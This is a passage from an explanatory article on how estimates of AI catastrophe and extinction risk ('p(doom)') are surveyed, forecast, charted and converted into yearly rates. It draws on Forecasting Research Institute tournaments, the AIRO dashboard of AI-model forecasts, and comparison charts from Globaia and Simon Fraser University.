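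Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a close copy of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers. The organisers thought that people who choose to attend such an event differ from researchers in general, though adding the word "unimpeded" to the question may also have raised the answers. Named lists have much the same problem. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers partly because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate.

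A survey with a perfect sample would still measure opinion, which may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to support a probability, whether forecasters use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents. Shendruk adds that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is a little too harsh, since averaging does cancel the random part of people's guesses, though not the errors that come from ignorance everybody shares.

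### Forecasts with a deadline

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its forecasters precise outcomes and dates. In its 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various subjects made forecasts and argued about them for several months. A catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, as Rose Hadshar and the institute explain. The institute has since asked about catastrophes of the same size twice more:

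| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026 | 5% | – |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 12.3% | – |

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction, an even wider gap than the experts' fourfold one.

Estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that things could go very badly, but later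 or less completely, which a table listing only "20%" and "0.12%" would not show.

The 2026 panel also made conditional forecasts, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two people who agree about how dangerous such AI would be could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of five only because they expect different rates of progress.

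The experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller losses like these, because people would still be alive to check the forecast and the answers might also reveal something about larger losses.

The same percentage can refer to disasters of very different sizes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Axios based the bar chart in its September explainer on this research. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Hubinger also said "more than 10 percent", but he was talking about roughly 8 billion deaths.

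### Asking the machines

The four AI models in the table belong to the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with reasons, and the institute publishes the median. The forecasts update weekly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results. The models' forecast probabilities of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity were 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by the end of 2050, compared with 0.3 and 2 percent in the human expert panel's earlier forecasts.

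An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark that July, which is a reason to take the numbers seriously. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual kinds of question. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. This counts against the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, though they could be wrong about the speed of progress and still right that people will survive it.

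AIRO's four models are also less independent than they look, since all of them come from OpenAI or Anthropic and were presumably trained on much of the same text. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Harford reported that the median fell from 6 percent to below 5 within about six weeks of the launch. Reassuring news may have caused the drop, but a median of four forecasts can easily move that much when only one or two of them change.

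*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a figure of about 10 percent from asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, which sets no date. The models may have reasoned their way to this figure, or they may have repeated the surveys and interviews in their training data.

The institute words its questions carefully, but its announcement also misreports Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate. It links to Axios and presents the figure as the chance of "human extinction" in the coming decades. Amodei gave that figure for things going "really, really badly" and did not specify a period.

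### Two charts and a common clock

Globaia's chart uses a different marker shape for each of four outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI ends or permanently subjugates humanity, people lose control of AI, or things go very badly. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that its author has revised. Globaia removed figures it couldn't trace to the person's own words. People who have never given a number appear in a separate band with a quotation.

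*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart hosted by Simon Fraser University, sorts people by their reasoning. The groups range from people who think external control of AI is enough to those who think nobody can solve alignment. The chart accompanies *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. Readers can easily see whether two people with similar estimates have similar reasons, but someone has to judge which group each person belongs in. Lina Khan would be hard to place because she gave no reason for her 15 percent estimate.

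The Simon Fraser chart also puts a dot beside people with a conflict of interest. Its key applies the dot to anyone who "builds or funds" the systems, while the note below mentions only people who lead or cofounded the companies. An investor would get a dot under the key but not under the note, and an employee with shares might not get one under the note either. The dot also can't show in which direction the conflict biases an estimate. A chief executive might understate the danger to reassure customers or, if the marketing theory is right, exaggerate it to impress investors.

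Globaia's yearly rates, which it works out only for forecasts with a date, come from a short formula. If P is the chance of disaster over T years and p is the chance in each year, then getting through the whole period means getting through every year:

1 − P = (1 − p)ᵀ, so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For a 10 percent risk over ten years and over a hundred, this gives

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05% a year

1 − 0.9^(1/100) = 0.11% a year

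The same 10 percent is therefore ten times as urgent in the first case. Globaia uses the formula to compare AI with dams, although a dam failure could not kill everyone. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, half the risk of failure that Globaia says society tolerates for a single dam. The AI experts' 3 percent is about one in 2,500 a year, four times the limit for the dam.

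The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is a reasonable simplification for an old dam but a poor one for AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked experts directly for a yearly risk, that of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3 percent, but it rose to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AIRO's forecasts also imply a changing rate:

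| Period | Chance of AI catastrophe, if none has happened before | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.46% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5.6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 6.7% | 0.14% |

Spreading AIRO's 12.3 percent evenly up to 2100 gives about 0.18 percent a year. That is eighteen times AIRO's forecast for the first year and well below its yearly average for the 2030s and 2040s.

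The risk could fall later because if people keep control of superintelligence for twenty years, they will have good evidence that they can. Much of the danger may be concentrated in one period, like the danger of an operation, rather than spread evenly over the years. A yearly rate still helps readers notice when two identical percentages cover very different periods, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk in a particular year.

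### What the extra columns cost

The careful compilations reach far fewer people. One copy of the post announcing AIRO shows nine likes, while Coxon's post about the end of the decade had 119,000 likes when Zeteo reproduced it that same week. A resignation on X was always going to draw more attention than a research newsletter, but the institute's definition of a catastrophe is also much harder to repeat than "it could kill us all".

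The columns also take work to maintain, because somebody has to read the whole interview to fill in the outcome and the condition, and do it again when the person changes their mind. PauseAI and Wikipedia were still adding people to their lists in 2026, long after AI Impacts had stopped editing its table. Wikipedia's row for Christiano is imperfect, but it is a better guide to his current view than a well-labelled row from 2019.

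Design can reduce some of these drawbacks. A screenshot keeps Globaia's marker shapes and Simon Fraser's dots, but it loses Globaia's exact wording, dates and citations, which appear only when a reader points at a row. Some figures also need little explanation. "More than 10 percent, everyone dead by September 2036" fits in a headline and includes both the outcome and the deadline. Christiano's 2023 estimates are harder to shorten because he gave three overlapping outcomes, only two of which had a time limit.
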